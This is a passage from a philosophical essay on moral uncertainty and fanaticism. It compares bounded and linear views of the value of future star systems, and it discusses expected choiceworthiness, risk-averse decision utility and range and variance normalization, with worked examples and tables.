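Someone who gives the two views equal credence can discount only some of the gambles the linear view supports, not the view itself. If she ignores chances below one in a million, she would refuse a 10^-21 chance of the best feasible future, but she would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a chance of that future just above one in a million, with extinction otherwise.

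### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that fanaticism is more plausible than what we would have to believe to reject it. His main example is a choice between donating $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria with certainty and donating it to speculative research that has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Preferring the research seems absurd, but Wilkinson cites evidence that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million.

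This is a reason to distrust a strong reaction against the research, but it doesn't directly support funding it. The jurors failed to distinguish between small probabilities, and people who make that mistake could overvalue a tiny chance as easily as undervalue it.

Monton objects to fanaticism on the ground that people live only once, so they can't count on rare successes to make up for repeated losses. Wilkinson replies that many different agents make moral decisions, and that if they all maximized expected value, even very unlikely gambles would eventually succeed. That may be true of charitable donations, but if a gamble fails and causes extinction, humanity can't try again.

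Wilkinson also appeals to *scale independence*, the principle that multiplying the value of every outcome by the same factor shouldn't change how two gambles compare. He shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either violate this principle or let an imperceptible difference in probability outweigh any difference in the prize.

The bounded view in the running example favours a 90% chance of two star systems over one for certain, but ten for certain over a 90% chance of twenty. This doesn't violate the principle, which is about value, because on this view twenty star systems aren't worth twice as much as ten. The argument is more of a problem for someone who thinks value is linear but still wants to avoid fanatical gambles.

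Wilkinson's *Indology Objection* applies more widely. Uncertainty about unaffected parts of the world can make a risky option stochastically dominate a safe one. This uncertainty might be about how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. If fanaticism is false, there are cases where the risky option is better given this uncertainty, but would not be better if the answer were known, whatever it was. A person could therefore know before doing any research that the results would overturn her ranking.

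Russell shows that this argument undermines itself. It assumes that an option can't be better overall if it isn't better given any possible answer to a question. But the two St. Petersburg-like gambles violate this principle, and fanaticism implies that such gambles exist. The principle and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism.

Separability leads to a similar conflict, even though the case for the linear view starts from it. Suppose only the number of happy lives matters. Lottery W creates 2, 4, 8, … lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and lotteries X and Y each create 1, 3, 7, … lives with the same probabilities. W is better than either X or Y. If separability holds for gambles, then creating W's number of lives both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than running X here and Y there.

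But suppose an extra coin toss links X and Y. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice the number W creates. On tails, they swap. X and Y still have the right probabilities, but together they always create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W, so the two arrangements must be equally good.

Restricting separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. Russell finds the restricted principle less compelling, because the reasons for accepting it seem to apply equally to the unrestricted one, and is undecided whether fanaticism is true. Wilkinson maintains in a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, that a related argument for fanaticism survives these objections.

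### Infinite stakes

Accepting fanaticism has further consequences if infinite value is possible. Infinitely many good lives are worth no more than the limit on a bounded view, but they are infinitely valuable on total welfarism. If someone has any credence in total welfarism, MEC therefore ranks even the tiniest chance of creating those lives above any finite good. If they also have some credence in theories on which the same option could be infinitely bad, its expected choiceworthiness is undefined, and MEC gives no guidance.

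Number systems that distinguish between sizes of infinity can make such sums well defined. But Baker points out that one millionth of an infinite quantity would still exceed every finite one, so theories with infinite stakes would dominate. Anyone who accepted this would have to make studying such theories a top priority, which Baker expects would take them from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism.

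Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the practical effects might be less drastic, because a long-lived, flourishing civilisation is probably best placed to find any way of creating infinite value. The reasons for protecting it would still be strange. Preventing a disaster would matter mainly because it preserved a remote chance of infinite value, and the people it saved would hardly count.

This reasoning could reverse the linear view's ranking in the running example. With equal credence in the two views, MEC ranks a 10^-21 chance of the best feasible future above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. But that gamble would almost certainly end in extinction, which would end any search for infinite value. If the inhabitants of common-sense utopia had even a one-in-a-billion chance of eventually finding a way to create infinite value, the guarantee would be the better option.

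## Bounded decision utility combined with unbounded value

A person may think that every additional good world adds as much value as the one before, and also that nobody should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a tiny chance of something vastly larger. These beliefs conflict only if she has to maximize expected value. She could instead hold a hybrid position and maximize the expectation of a *decision utility* that levels off as good worlds are added, while value keeps growing linearly. She would then decline extreme gambles because she is averse to risk.

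Baker explains the difference with money. Someone choosing between $49 for certain and a 50% chance of $100 has to take the gamble if she maximizes expected dollars, but she may take the $49 if she maximizes the expectation of a function that rises more and more slowly with dollars. The usual reason for using such a function is that an extra dollar benefits a rich person less. The hybrid position uses the same kind of function but not for that reason, since it holds that the last good world is as valuable as the first.

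### One ranking of gambles, two accounts of value

Let v be the value of an outcome, and let U be an increasing function of v with an upper limit. The hybrid ranks options by their expected U. In the running example, v is the number of well-used star systems, x. If U(v) = 1 − 5^(−v), a gamble that yields xᵢ star systems with probability pᵢ scores

Σ pᵢ·(1 − 5^(−xᵢ)).

This equals the gamble's expected value on the bounded view, so the break-even probability is again 0.8. If a person is sure of her axiology, her choices between gambles cannot reveal which of the two positions she holds.

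The bounded view and the hybrid rank sure outcomes in the same order, since more is better on both, but they disagree about how much better. On the bounded view, the second star system adds a fifth as much value as the first, and the tenth adds about a two-millionth as much. On the hybrid, each adds the same amount. This could matter when reasons to do good have to be weighed against other reasons. If someone could secure a tenth star system only by breaking a promise, her reason to break it would be almost nonexistent on the bounded view, but on the hybrid it would be as strong as if the system were the first.

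The hybrid therefore works only if "how much better" means something apart from gambles. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney distinguishes two ways of defending the rule of maximizing expectations. On the primitive version, amounts of value come from elsewhere, such as ethical judgments, and the rule is to maximize their expectation. On the axiomatic version, the amounts only represent a ranking of gambles, so v could only be U itself. The hybrid uses the primitive account of value without the rule. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, likewise says that without an objective measure of how good outcomes are, risk aversion about value may make no sense if it is modelled only through utility.

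Tarsney describes one way to get such a measure without gambles. Suppose we rank combinations of what happens here and what happens elsewhere, and the ranking of two alternatives here never depends on what happens elsewhere. Given some technical conditions, we can assign numbers to the parts so that combinations rank by their sum, and only the zero points and the unit are arbitrary. Applied to star systems, this procedure yields x even for someone who holds the bounded view, because she ranks sure outcomes in the same order as someone who holds the linear view. She can therefore agree that this quantity adds up across star systems but deny that it is value.

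### Whether a small utopia counts as mostly great

Moorhouse and MacAskill define a future's value by comparing that future with gambles. Under this definition, if U determines which gambles are better, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, the hybrid counts as a bounded view, and 0.43 of a star system is enough for a mostly-great future. If value is instead the quantity the axiology assigns, common-sense utopia is worth 10^-22, and a mostly-great future still needs more than half of the affectable universe.

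The hybrid could also be a claim about rational choice alone. The gamble with the higher expected value would then be better, and U would only determine when people may or must choose a worse one. This position is linear, and it is fussy even by Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition.

The hybrid can also naturally avoid the fussiness of bounded views that score goods and bads separately, because U takes total value as its input, and on a linear view that total is already goods minus bads. The Forethought essay objects to bounded views that net out goods and bads. On such views, if a future contains a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to balance them, adding a single common-sense utopia moves it from as good as extinction to mostly great, although hardly anything has changed. A defender of the hybrid can say that the future's value has hardly changed, and that only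 the person's willingness to gamble with it has changed.

U must also be defined for negative values, and neither obvious choice is attractive. If the exponential formula continues below zero, ten star systems of pure bads have a utility of about −9.8 million. A person with this U would choose extinction over the best feasible future if that future carried more than a one-in-ten-million risk of those ten systems. Baker's example, U(v) = 100·tanh(v/100), levels off at −100 as well as at 100 (tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve through zero). A person with that function avoids risk among gains but seeks it among losses, so she would prefer an even chance of losing a million units to a certain loss of 200.

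### Inside one theory or across several

Someone who is unsure between axiologies has to decide where to apply the bounded utility function U. She could build it into the linear view, making that view risk-averse. Both of her views would then have a break-even probability of 0.8, and so would any mixture of them, whatever the exchange rate. But this replaces the risk-neutral linear theory with a different one and doesn't rule out the original. If she keeps 1% credence in the original and sets the exchange rate so that her theories agree on the value of the first good lives, her break-even probability returns to 5 × 10^-21.

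Baker considers applying U to choiceworthiness across theories. Each theory scores every option on a common scale, U transforms the scores, and the person maximizes expected utility (MEU). Suppose she has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one, and has to choose between options Φ and Ψ.

| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choiceworthiness of Φ | 10 | 5 | 10 |
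| Choiceworthiness of Ψ | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 |
| Utility of Φ | 9.97 | 5 | 9.97 |
| Utility of Ψ | 5 | 100 | 5 |

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) recommends Ψ, even though the decision-maker is almost certain that Φ is right. With the bounded decision utility U(x) = 100·tanh(x/100), the recommendation changes to Φ. It would still be Φ if the fanatical theory's stakes were infinite, because U can never exceed 100.

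The same limit can give nearly equal utilities to values whose difference ought to count. In Baker's counterexample, Φ is worth 100,000 on one theory and nothing on a second, while Ψ is worth nothing on the first and 10,000 on the second. Credence is 0.49 in the first theory and 0.51 in the second. Ten times as much is at stake on the first, so Φ seems clearly right, and MEC favours it by 49,000 to 5,100. But 100,000 and 10,000 both have a utility of almost exactly 100, so MEU favours Ψ by 51 to 49. A function with a higher limit would fix this case, but the same problem would arise in a similar case with larger numbers.

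An option's outcome may be uncertain even given a theory, so applying U across theories requires a further choice. U could transform each view's expected score for the option or its score for each possible outcome. The table shows the difference in the running example, assuming that the views agree about the first good lives and that U(v) = 1 − 5^(−v).

| Where U applies | Break-even probability, even credence | Break-even probability, certain of the linear view |
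|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (MEC) | 1.5 × 10^-22 | 10^-22 |
| To each view's score for the whole option | 0.43 | 10^-22 |
| To each view's score for each outcome | 0.83 | 0.8 |

Applying U to scores for whole options stops the linear view from overriding the bounded one, but it does not prevent fanaticism within the linear view. A person certain of the linear view ranks options exactly as she would without U, because an increasing function preserves the order of the scores. Once a person's credence in the linear view passes 73%, the break-even probability falls from an ordinary figure to about 10^-22. Applying U to scores for outcomes instead avoids this fall and treats moral and empirical uncertainty alike.

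### Uncertainty about whether to be risk averse

Baker's second objection is that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether risk aversion about choiceworthiness is appropriate, and if so how much. Such a person has some credence in both MEC and MEU. In the first example, Φ scores 10 and Ψ scores 15 under MEC, while Φ scores 9.97 and Ψ scores 5 under MEU. Baker points out that there is no accepted theory of how to combine these scores. If they just take another expectation, a credence in MEC of slightly under one half is enough for Ψ to win. If the fanatical theory's stakes rise from a million to a billion, a credence of one in 2,000 is enough, so swamping recurs at the level of uncertainty between MEC and MEU.

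Being unsure how high U's limit should be has a similar effect, because the versions with the highest limits contribute most when stakes are large.

One could refuse to take that second expectation, but Baker notes that MacAskill and others have defended very similar reasoning about decision theories. Causal decision theory counts only an act's effects, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for. They argue that someone unsure between the two should sometimes follow the evidential theory, even if she finds it less credible, because more is at stake if it is correct.

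Baker sketches a reply based on *hard externalism* about decision theory. On this view, a person unsure which decision theory is true ought simply to follow the true one, and there is no further rule for how to hedge. This protects the hybrid only if the true theory is non-fanatical and governs moral as well as empirical uncertainty, and if externalism about morality is false.

This asymmetry needs a defence, because the usual reasons for taking moral uncertainty seriously seem to apply equally to uncertainty about rational choice. A defender could plausibly say that the hierarchy of rules has to stop somewhere, but that doesn't help to show that it stops at MEU. If MEC were the true theory, then under hard externalism she should follow MEC, however sure she was that it was wrong.

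### What is better for everyone

Harsanyi's theorem was originally about people, but Beckstead and Thomas apply it to moral theories. If a ranking of gambles for a fixed population satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and always favours what is better for everyone, it must maximize a weighted sum of individual utilities. A bounded function of total welfare isn't such a sum, so the hybrid will sometimes favour an option that is worse for everyone in expectation.

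For example, suppose the inhabitants of ten star systems can keep their present lives, or take a 90% chance that everyone's lifetime welfare doubles and a 10% chance that it falls to zero. The gamble raises each person's expected welfare by 80%. But their present lives have a utility of 0.9999999 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.9, so the gamble is worse on the hybrid view. It is also worse on the bounded view, but someone who holds that view at least denies that value is the sum of people's welfare.

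One reply is that people may be risk averse about their own lives, in which case the gamble isn't better for each of them. This can justify caution in the example but not a limit on the total, because the sum over a large enough population exceeds any limit even if each person's utility is bounded.

A better reply is that individual prospects may not be all that matters. Suppose each of the ten star systems faces a 10% risk of destruction. If the risks are independent, about nine will survive. If the systems would all be destroyed together, there is a 10% chance that none survives. Every inhabitant's prospects are the same in both cases, so the linear view ranks them equally. The hybrid scores the independent risks at 0.999997 and the shared risk at 0.9, and many people would agree that losing everything at once is worse. This supports some aversion to shared catastrophe, but it does not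 come close to justifying the requirement of an 80% chance of 10^22 star systems before risking one.

### Long runs of choices

Someone who faces many gambles can expect her luck to even out, and some philosophers conclude that risk aversion should make little practical difference. Thoma (2019) uses this argument in *Risk aversion and the long run* against Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which lets an agent give less weight to the chance of doing well. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer a policy of always maximizing expected value.

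Wilkinson illustrates the argument with a $50 donation that can either cure one person of blindness for certain or fund lobbying with a one-in-100 chance of curing 101. A person whose utility is the natural logarithm of v + 1 prefers the certain cure if she chooses only once. If she makes the same choice 10,000 times, always lobbying has an expected utility of 9.22, compared with 9.21 for always taking the certain cure. Under the principle of *resolute choice*, she should follow the best overall sequence of choices, so she should lobby every time.

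But Wilkinson shows that the long-run argument has large exceptions, including the U of the running example. With an exponential function, willingness to take a bet never depends on how much a person already has, so repeating a choice never changes which option has the higher expected utility. Escaping the argument in this way hardly counts in U's favor. Suppose she chooses 100 times between one star system for certain and an even chance of ten. Gambling every time would yield about 500 star systems, and the chance that it would yield no more than the 100 she could have had for certain is about 10^-17. She still takes the safe option every time, because 100 star systems are within 10^-70 of the limit and the chance that every gamble fails is about 10^-30.

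Whether she gambles depends on how quickly U approaches its limit. With another bounded function, U(v) = v/(v + 0.25), common-sense utopia also has a utility of 0.8, but she switches to gambling if she faces the choice at least five times.

This also affects Wilkinson's theorem that expected utility and expected value rank the options the same way over a sufficiently long series of repeated choices if one option has a higher expected value and aversion to a fixed bet strictly rises or strictly falls as value grows. Baker's tanh function meets this condition. But the proof requires that the utility gap between two growing totals not shrink toward zero, and with a bounded function it does. Suppose the choice is between 100 units for certain and an even chance of 1,000. After n rounds, the utility of the safe total is less than 200e^(−2n) below the upper limit. Gambling leaves a 2^(−n) chance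 of having nothing, which lowers expected utility by 100 × 2^(−n). This loss is larger than the safe option's shortfall for every n, so the safe option always has the higher expected utility.

Wilkinson defends risk aversion more broadly by arguing that some of the most important decisions come only once, such as Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's to research new breeds of wheat. For any fixed number of later choices, the stakes of the present one can be high enough that a risk-averse agent still departs from maximising expected value. A gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is as clear an example of such high stakes as there could be.

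### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Risks that have nothing to do with a choice can have the same effect as repeating it. As before, let W be the unknown amount of good elsewhere. Suppose a person can have one star system for certain, or N star systems with probability p and none otherwise. The gamble stochastically dominates the certainty if

p·P(t − N < W ≤ t) ≥ P(t − 1 < W ≤ t) for every t.

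Anyone who maximizes the expectation of an increasing, bounded function of total value must then prefer the gamble, however risk averse she is. (The exponential U falls without limit below zero, so it can give every option an expected utility of minus infinity if W could be very negative.)

Suppose W is equally likely to be positive or negative and its probability falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, over a scale of s star systems. The condition becomes

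p ≥ (1 − e^(−1/s)) / (1 − e^(−N/s)).

If N is small compared with s, the threshold is about 1/N, as it is for someone who maximizes expected value. But however large the prize, the threshold never falls below about 1/s. *Exceeding Expectations* describes the same general pattern, in which enough background uncertainty makes the option with the higher expectation dominate, but this is harder when its advantage depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Tarsney takes stochastic dominance to be a plausible complete theory of rational choice, which would make declining such long shots permissible but not required.

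In the running example, the result depends on s. If s were a million star systems, a person could decline any prize with a chance below one in a million, even the best feasible future. If s is 1.5 × 10^24, the threshold for that future is about 1.003 × 10^-22, almost the same as the linear figure. Dominance would stop applying only for prizes far larger than humanity could reach. So a person who applies U to the value of the whole world, and is this uncertain about the rest of it, ranks one star system against the whole affectable universe as a risk-neutral person would.

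She can avoid this by applying U only to the difference she makes, but then, like someone with a difference-making view, she will rank some dominated options above the ones that dominate them. She may also think it quite possible that nothing of value exists elsewhere. Even a 0.4% probability that W is exactly zero stops an even chance of the best feasible future from dominating a single star system, so her attitude to risk matters again.

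### How much one would want an option if a theory were true

A related proposal changes the numbers that go into the calculation instead of applying one curve to all of them. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, argues that MEC goes wrong by taking its values directly from moral theories. Decision theory normally works with what agents want. So for each theory, a person should ask how much she would want an option on the supposition that the theory was true, and then choose the option A with the highest

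ED(A) = Σ d(A | Tⱼ)·P(Tⱼ),

where d(A | Tⱼ) is the strength of that desire and P(Tⱼ) her credence in theory Tⱼ.

Makins gives the example of a lottery winner who can give to a malaria charity or help her relatives. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which giving to the charity is worth 1,000 and helping her relatives 10, and 0.6 in a theory on which they are worth 40 and 60. MEC favours the charity by 424 to 40. But even supposing the impartial theory were true, she might not prefer giving to the charity by anything like 990. If her desires match the other theory's margin of 20, she should help her relatives as long as her margin on the impartial theory is below 30.

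In the running example, suppose she would want common-sense utopia equally on both views. She would want the best feasible future 1.25 times as much on the bounded view and 100 times as much on the linear view. If she gives the two views equal credence, her break-even probability is about 2%. If her desires followed the linear view exactly, that probability would be 2 × 10^-22.

Because all the desires belong to one person, nobody has to establish how units of value compare across theories. The method also covers theories that don't assign numerical values, such as the Ten Commandments. The philosopher Richard Bradley has argued that it is confused to compare desires formed under different suppositions. Makins replies that people do this all the time, as when they want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains.

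A more serious worry comes from *motivational internalism*, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate. If accepting a high-stakes theory always produced a correspondingly strong desire, swamping would return. Makins answers that swamping can still be avoided on a weaker internalism, where moral judgments always motivate but other considerations can outweigh them. Anyone who thinks that moral judgments override everything else has little reason to object to swamping.

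The proposal works best for people who care about things besides morality. A person who wants only to do what is best, in proportion to how good it is, gets the same recommendations as under MEC. Makins accepts this because someone with such extreme desires should expect them to dominate her choices. But a person torn between the linear and bounded views may be asking how much she ought to care about distant galaxies if the linear view is true. An account of instrumental rationality takes her answer as given. Makins allows that she could be perfectly rational in this sense and still open to moral criticism for caring too little.

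## Range and variance normalization

Makins lets a person's own desires limit how much an extreme theory can count. Another way to prevent swamping is to rescale the theories' values by a fixed rule before adding them up, so that neither theory counts for more just because its numbers are larger. Such rules rest on the *principle of equal say*, which holds that if a person has equal credence in two views, they should have equal influence on her decisions.

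MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, motivate the principle of equal say with the total and average views of population ethics. If we assume the two views agree about worlds with a single inhabitant, the total view settles almost every real choice about population, even for someone who finds the average view much more credible. If we instead assume they agree about worlds with 10^100 people, the average view settles almost all of these choices. Both assumptions seem partisan, and the principle is meant to pick out a neutral scale.

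A normalization rule might be meant to describe how theories really compare, to replace the real comparison where it would give one theory too much influence, or to supply a scale where no real comparison exists. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree among themselves about whether the principle of equal say is any guide to how theories really compare. They grant that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so if very little is at stake on some theory, a description of how it compares with others should reflect that. They think the principle is more plausible for the other two purposes.

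### Equal range

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed that the best option in any situation should count as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues quote Lockhart's defence of this as "a principle of fair competition among moral theories". If minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values that any option has on view i, the rule replaces each value vᵢ(a) with

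(vᵢ(a) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

Lockhart applies the rule only to the options at hand. Consider someone with even credence in the linear and bounded views who must choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a chance p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. For any p between 10^-22 and 0.8, the gamble is better on the linear view and the guarantee is better on the bounded view. Each option therefore scores 1 on one view and 0 on the other, so the options tie at every such p. With 51% credence in the linear view, she should take the gamble at any chance above 10^-22, but with 49% she should take it only if the chance is at least 0.8. So in a choice between two options, the rule amounts to following the more credible view, regardless of the stakes.

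The rule can also produce cyclic preferences. Suppose someone has a credence of one third in each of three views, which rank three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. In pairwise choices, the rule favours A over B, B over C, and C over A, because two of the three views rank each pair that way.

For these reasons, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer a *broad* version, which fixes the scale once using all the options a person might face, to a *narrow* version like Lockhart's. A broad version also lets some decisions matter more than others on a given theory, so a choice about whether to lie can be very important for a Kantian and unimportant for a utilitarian. In their book of the same year, however, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version, partly because hardly anyone could say where an option ranks among all possible options.

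If we apply the broad rule to the futures in the running example, the range is from extinction to the best feasible future. The linear and bounded views both already value the first at 0 and the second at 1, so with even credence the break-even probability is 0.4, the same figure we got by assuming that the two views have equal stakes.

The rule depends on what counts as the best possible option. If we count merely conceivable futures with up to M well-used star systems, the best feasible future scores only N/M on the linear view but still almost exactly 1 on the bounded view. If M is a hundred times N, the break-even probability is 0.79. As M grows further, it approaches 0.8, the figure for someone certain of the bounded view. A truly unbounded view has no highest value, so strictly the rule gives no answer, as Andrew Sepielli has objected. But as the range we allow grows, any finite difference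 takes up a smaller share of it, and in the limit the linear view has no weight.

Limiting the range to feasible futures avoids this problem but brings back the cosmology objection, because the cosmological discoveries of the 1920s would have cut the linear view's weight by a factor of a billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this objection rules out any normalization that uses the best or worst feasible future as a fixed point.

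A problem with range normalization is that it can make a choice depend on galaxies that neither option affects. Suppose someone divides her credence evenly between the linear and bounded views and believes that 10^13 star systems are within reach, a billionth of the figure in the running example. She can guarantee that humanity puts 10^12 of them to good use, or take a 95% chance of 5 × 10^12, with extinction otherwise. The gamble is better by 0.375 on the linear view and worse by 0.05 on the bounded view, so she should take it. Then she learns that more galaxies, which neither option affects, bring the total within reach to 10^22 star systems. The gamble's advantage on the linear view shrinks to less than a billionth, and she should now choose the guarantee.

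A defender of the normalization could say that influence is like a fixed budget, and that someone who discovers larger opportunities should save more of it for them. This makes some sense if the normalization is meant to divide influence fairly over a lifetime of decisions, but none if it is meant to describe how much a star system is worth on the linear view.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also object that equal range depends only on a theory's extremes. They describe someone with 99% credence in a bounded form of utilitarianism, on which value ranges from that of ten billion lives of agony to that of ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If the ranges are equal, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as going from the best outcome to the worst is on the utilitarian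 one. She should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million.

The absolutist theory has this much influence because it puts nearly every option at the top or bottom of its range. On the utilitarian theory, most options lie close together and only a few are extreme. In the running example, most futures likewise lie near 0 or 1 on the bounded view and near 0 on the linear view. Scaling both views to the same range therefore gives the bounded view more influence over typical choices.

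### Equal variance

Variance measures how widely values are spread around their average, taking all of them into account. If π(o) is the weight of outcome o, with weights that sum to 1, the mean and variance of view i are

μᵢ = Σ π(o)·vᵢ(o) and σᵢ² = Σ π(o)·(vᵢ(o) − μᵢ)².

The square root of the variance, σᵢ, is the standard deviation. *Variance normalization* replaces each value with (vᵢ(o) − μᵢ)/σᵢ, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the mean. Statisticians call this a z-score and use it to compare quantities without a common unit, such as marks in two different exams.

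MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a geometric argument for variance normalization. A view on which every option is equally good has no influence on any decision, so they measure a view's influence by its distance from indifference. With two options, we can plot a view as a point whose coordinates are the values of the options. Indifferent views lie on the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal. A view that assigns 3 and 4 lies about 0.7 from that line, and one that assigns −4 and 1 lies about 3.5 from it. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 2.5, in the same ratio of one to five. Distance is proportional to standard deviation for any finite number of options, so giving every view the same standard deviation puts them all at the same distance from indifference.

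The argument assumes that ordinary straight-line distance is the right measure. If we instead measure distance by the largest single difference, the same reasoning leads to giving every theory an equal range. If we add up the sizes of the differences, it leads to giving every theory an equal average distance from its median. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct, though it has the attraction of treating all directions alike.

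They also offer an argument based on voting power, which is a voter's chance of casting the decisive vote when all the ways others might vote are equally likely. Suppose we know nothing about how a person divides her credence, and we slightly increase her credence in one view. On average, her decisions will then be slightly better by that view's standards. Equal say could mean that this improvement, measured on the normalized scale, is the same size for every view. Depending on the other assumptions, this leads either to equal variance or to equal average difference between two randomly chosen options. They tentatively favour variance because both lines of argument can lead to it.

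Sepielli objected that equalizing the range is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalize the distance between the best option and the average one. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point using the distance between the average and the worst. The choice matters, for example, if extinction has a weight of 0.2, common-sense utopia 0.79 and the best feasible future 0.01.

| Quantity that is equal on both views | Break-even probability, even credence |
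|---|---|
| Best minus mean | 0.59 |
| Best minus worst (range) | 0.4 |
| Variance | 0.19 |
| Average difference between two random outcomes | 0.057 |
| Average distance from the median | 0.047 |
| Mean minus worst | 0.012 |

The arguments for equal say exclude the rules in the top and bottom rows. If one view is another turned upside down, the two should surely have equal say, but both of these rules favour one of them. The other four rules give such pairs equal say, but their results still differ by a factor of more than eight.

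### Which futures the prior makes rare

Moorhouse and MacAskill find variance normalization more plausible than its statistical alternatives. They write that when variances are equal, the gap between extinction and the best futures is larger on an unbounded view than on bounded ones, so the unbounded view has more influence over choices that aim for the best futures. They take the weights from a fixed prior distribution over outcomes, and whether the claim holds depends on that prior.

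In the running example, extinction and the best feasible future are one unit apart on both views. After normalization, the gap is 1/σ_L on the linear view and 1/σ_B on the bounded view, so the ratio of the linear view's stakes to the bounded view's is R = σ_B/σ_L. With equal credence in the two views, the break-even probability is 0.8/(1 + R), if we ignore the 10^-22 that common-sense utopia is worth on the linear view.

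| Prior for extinction, common-sense utopia, best feasible future | σ_L | σ_B | R | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 0.2, 0.79, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.2, 0.7999, 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 32 | 0.024 |
| 0.01, 0.79, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

If the three futures are equally likely, the gap is slightly larger on the bounded view, contrary to the claim. In the next two rows, where the best feasible future is unlikely, the gap is larger on the linear view. The last row is the second row with the probabilities of extinction and the best feasible future swapped, and the gap is again larger on the bounded view.

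There is an exact condition. Write e, c and f for the prior probabilities of extinction, common-sense utopia and the best feasible future. Then

σ_B² − σ_L² = 0.64·c·(e − 1.5f).

The linear view has the larger gap when extinction is more than 1.5 times as likely as the best feasible future (e > 1.5f). The probability of common-sense utopia doesn't affect which gap is larger. The exceptional outcome on the linear view is the best feasible future, since the other two are almost equally bad, while on the bounded view it is extinction. Making an outcome less likely reduces the spread on the view where it is exceptional, and normalization compensates by stretching that view's scale.

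Variance therefore favours the linear view only if great futures are rare in the prior, which they may well be. The best feasible future is defined as about the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes, which suggests a probability of around one in 10,000, as in the third row. A less artificial prior supports the same conclusion. If extinction has a probability of 0.2, and the other 0.8 is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude from one well-used star system to 10^22, then R is about 4.6 and the break-even probability is 0.14.

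Even so, the linear view comes nowhere near swamping the bounded view. R is so small because the standard deviation on the linear view falls only with the square root of f. The break-even probability would fall to one in a billion only if the prior probability of the best feasible future were about 10^-19. If the prior excluded that future, normalizing would amount to assuming that the two views agree about common-sense utopia, and the break-even probability would fall to 2 × 10^-22.

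The results also depend on how we divide up outcomes. If we give the three futures in the first row equal weight because we counted them, then counting extinction through war and extinction through disease as separate outcomes raises extinction's share to a half. R rises from 0.92 to 1.05, and the linear view now has the larger gap. MacAskill and colleagues respond that each outcome needs a size, so that when we divide one in two, the parts share its original weight. This solves the problem, but we then have to justify the weights.

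### Infinite variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord take the weights from a person's *fundamental prior*, the credences she has before taking any evidence into account. No discovery can change these, so the exchange rate between the views stays fixed. If the weights came from her current credences, they would change as she learned, and the cosmology objection would apply to variance too. For example, if she came to believe that a billion times as many stars were within reach, the standard deviation on the linear view, measured in star systems, would rise about a billionfold, and a project of fixed size would have a billionth of its former weight.

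But a prior that comes before all evidence has to allow for universes much larger than ours. Suppose that, in the second row's prior, we move a probability of one in 10,000 from common-sense utopia to futures with 10^31 well-used star systems, a billion times as many as are within reach. The standard deviation on the linear view rises from 10^21 star systems to 10^29. R falls to about 3 × 10^-8, and the break-even probability is 0.8 to seven decimal places. Under the fundamental prior, astronomers' discoveries don't reduce the linear view's weight, but only because the possibility of a larger universe has already reduced it to almost nothing.

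If we allow for larger and larger futures, the variance on the linear view may be infinite, depending on how quickly the probabilities fall. The variance is finite if a tenfold increase in size always reduces the chance of a future at least that large by more than a factor of 100, and infinite if the chance always falls by a factor of 100 or less. If it is infinite, dividing by the standard deviation reduces every finite difference on the linear view to zero. The standard deviation on the bounded view is always finite, so the bounded view's recommendations swamp those of the linear view, even if the person is 99% sure that the bounded view is false.

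According to MacAskill and colleagues, one advantage of variance normalization is that it can handle many unbounded theories that range normalization cannot. They say "many" because the variance is finite only if extreme values are rare enough. Our uncertainty about the size of the universe has a heavy tail, so we can't assume that the variance is finite, though the heavy tail doesn't show that it is infinite.

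We could cut the prior off at some maximum size, but the linear view's weight would then depend on that arbitrary cutoff. We could also equalize the average difference between two random outcomes, which is finite as long as each tenfold increase in size reduces the probability by more than a factor of ten. This allows for some heavier tails, but in a prior modelled on the St. Petersburg game, where each doubling of size halves the probability, the average difference is also infinite.

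### Options that nobody would choose

Normalization by spread can let an option affect a decision even when nobody would choose it. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of Abdullah, who runs a philanthropic fund and has received four applications. He is unsure whether all sentient creatures have moral status or only humans do.

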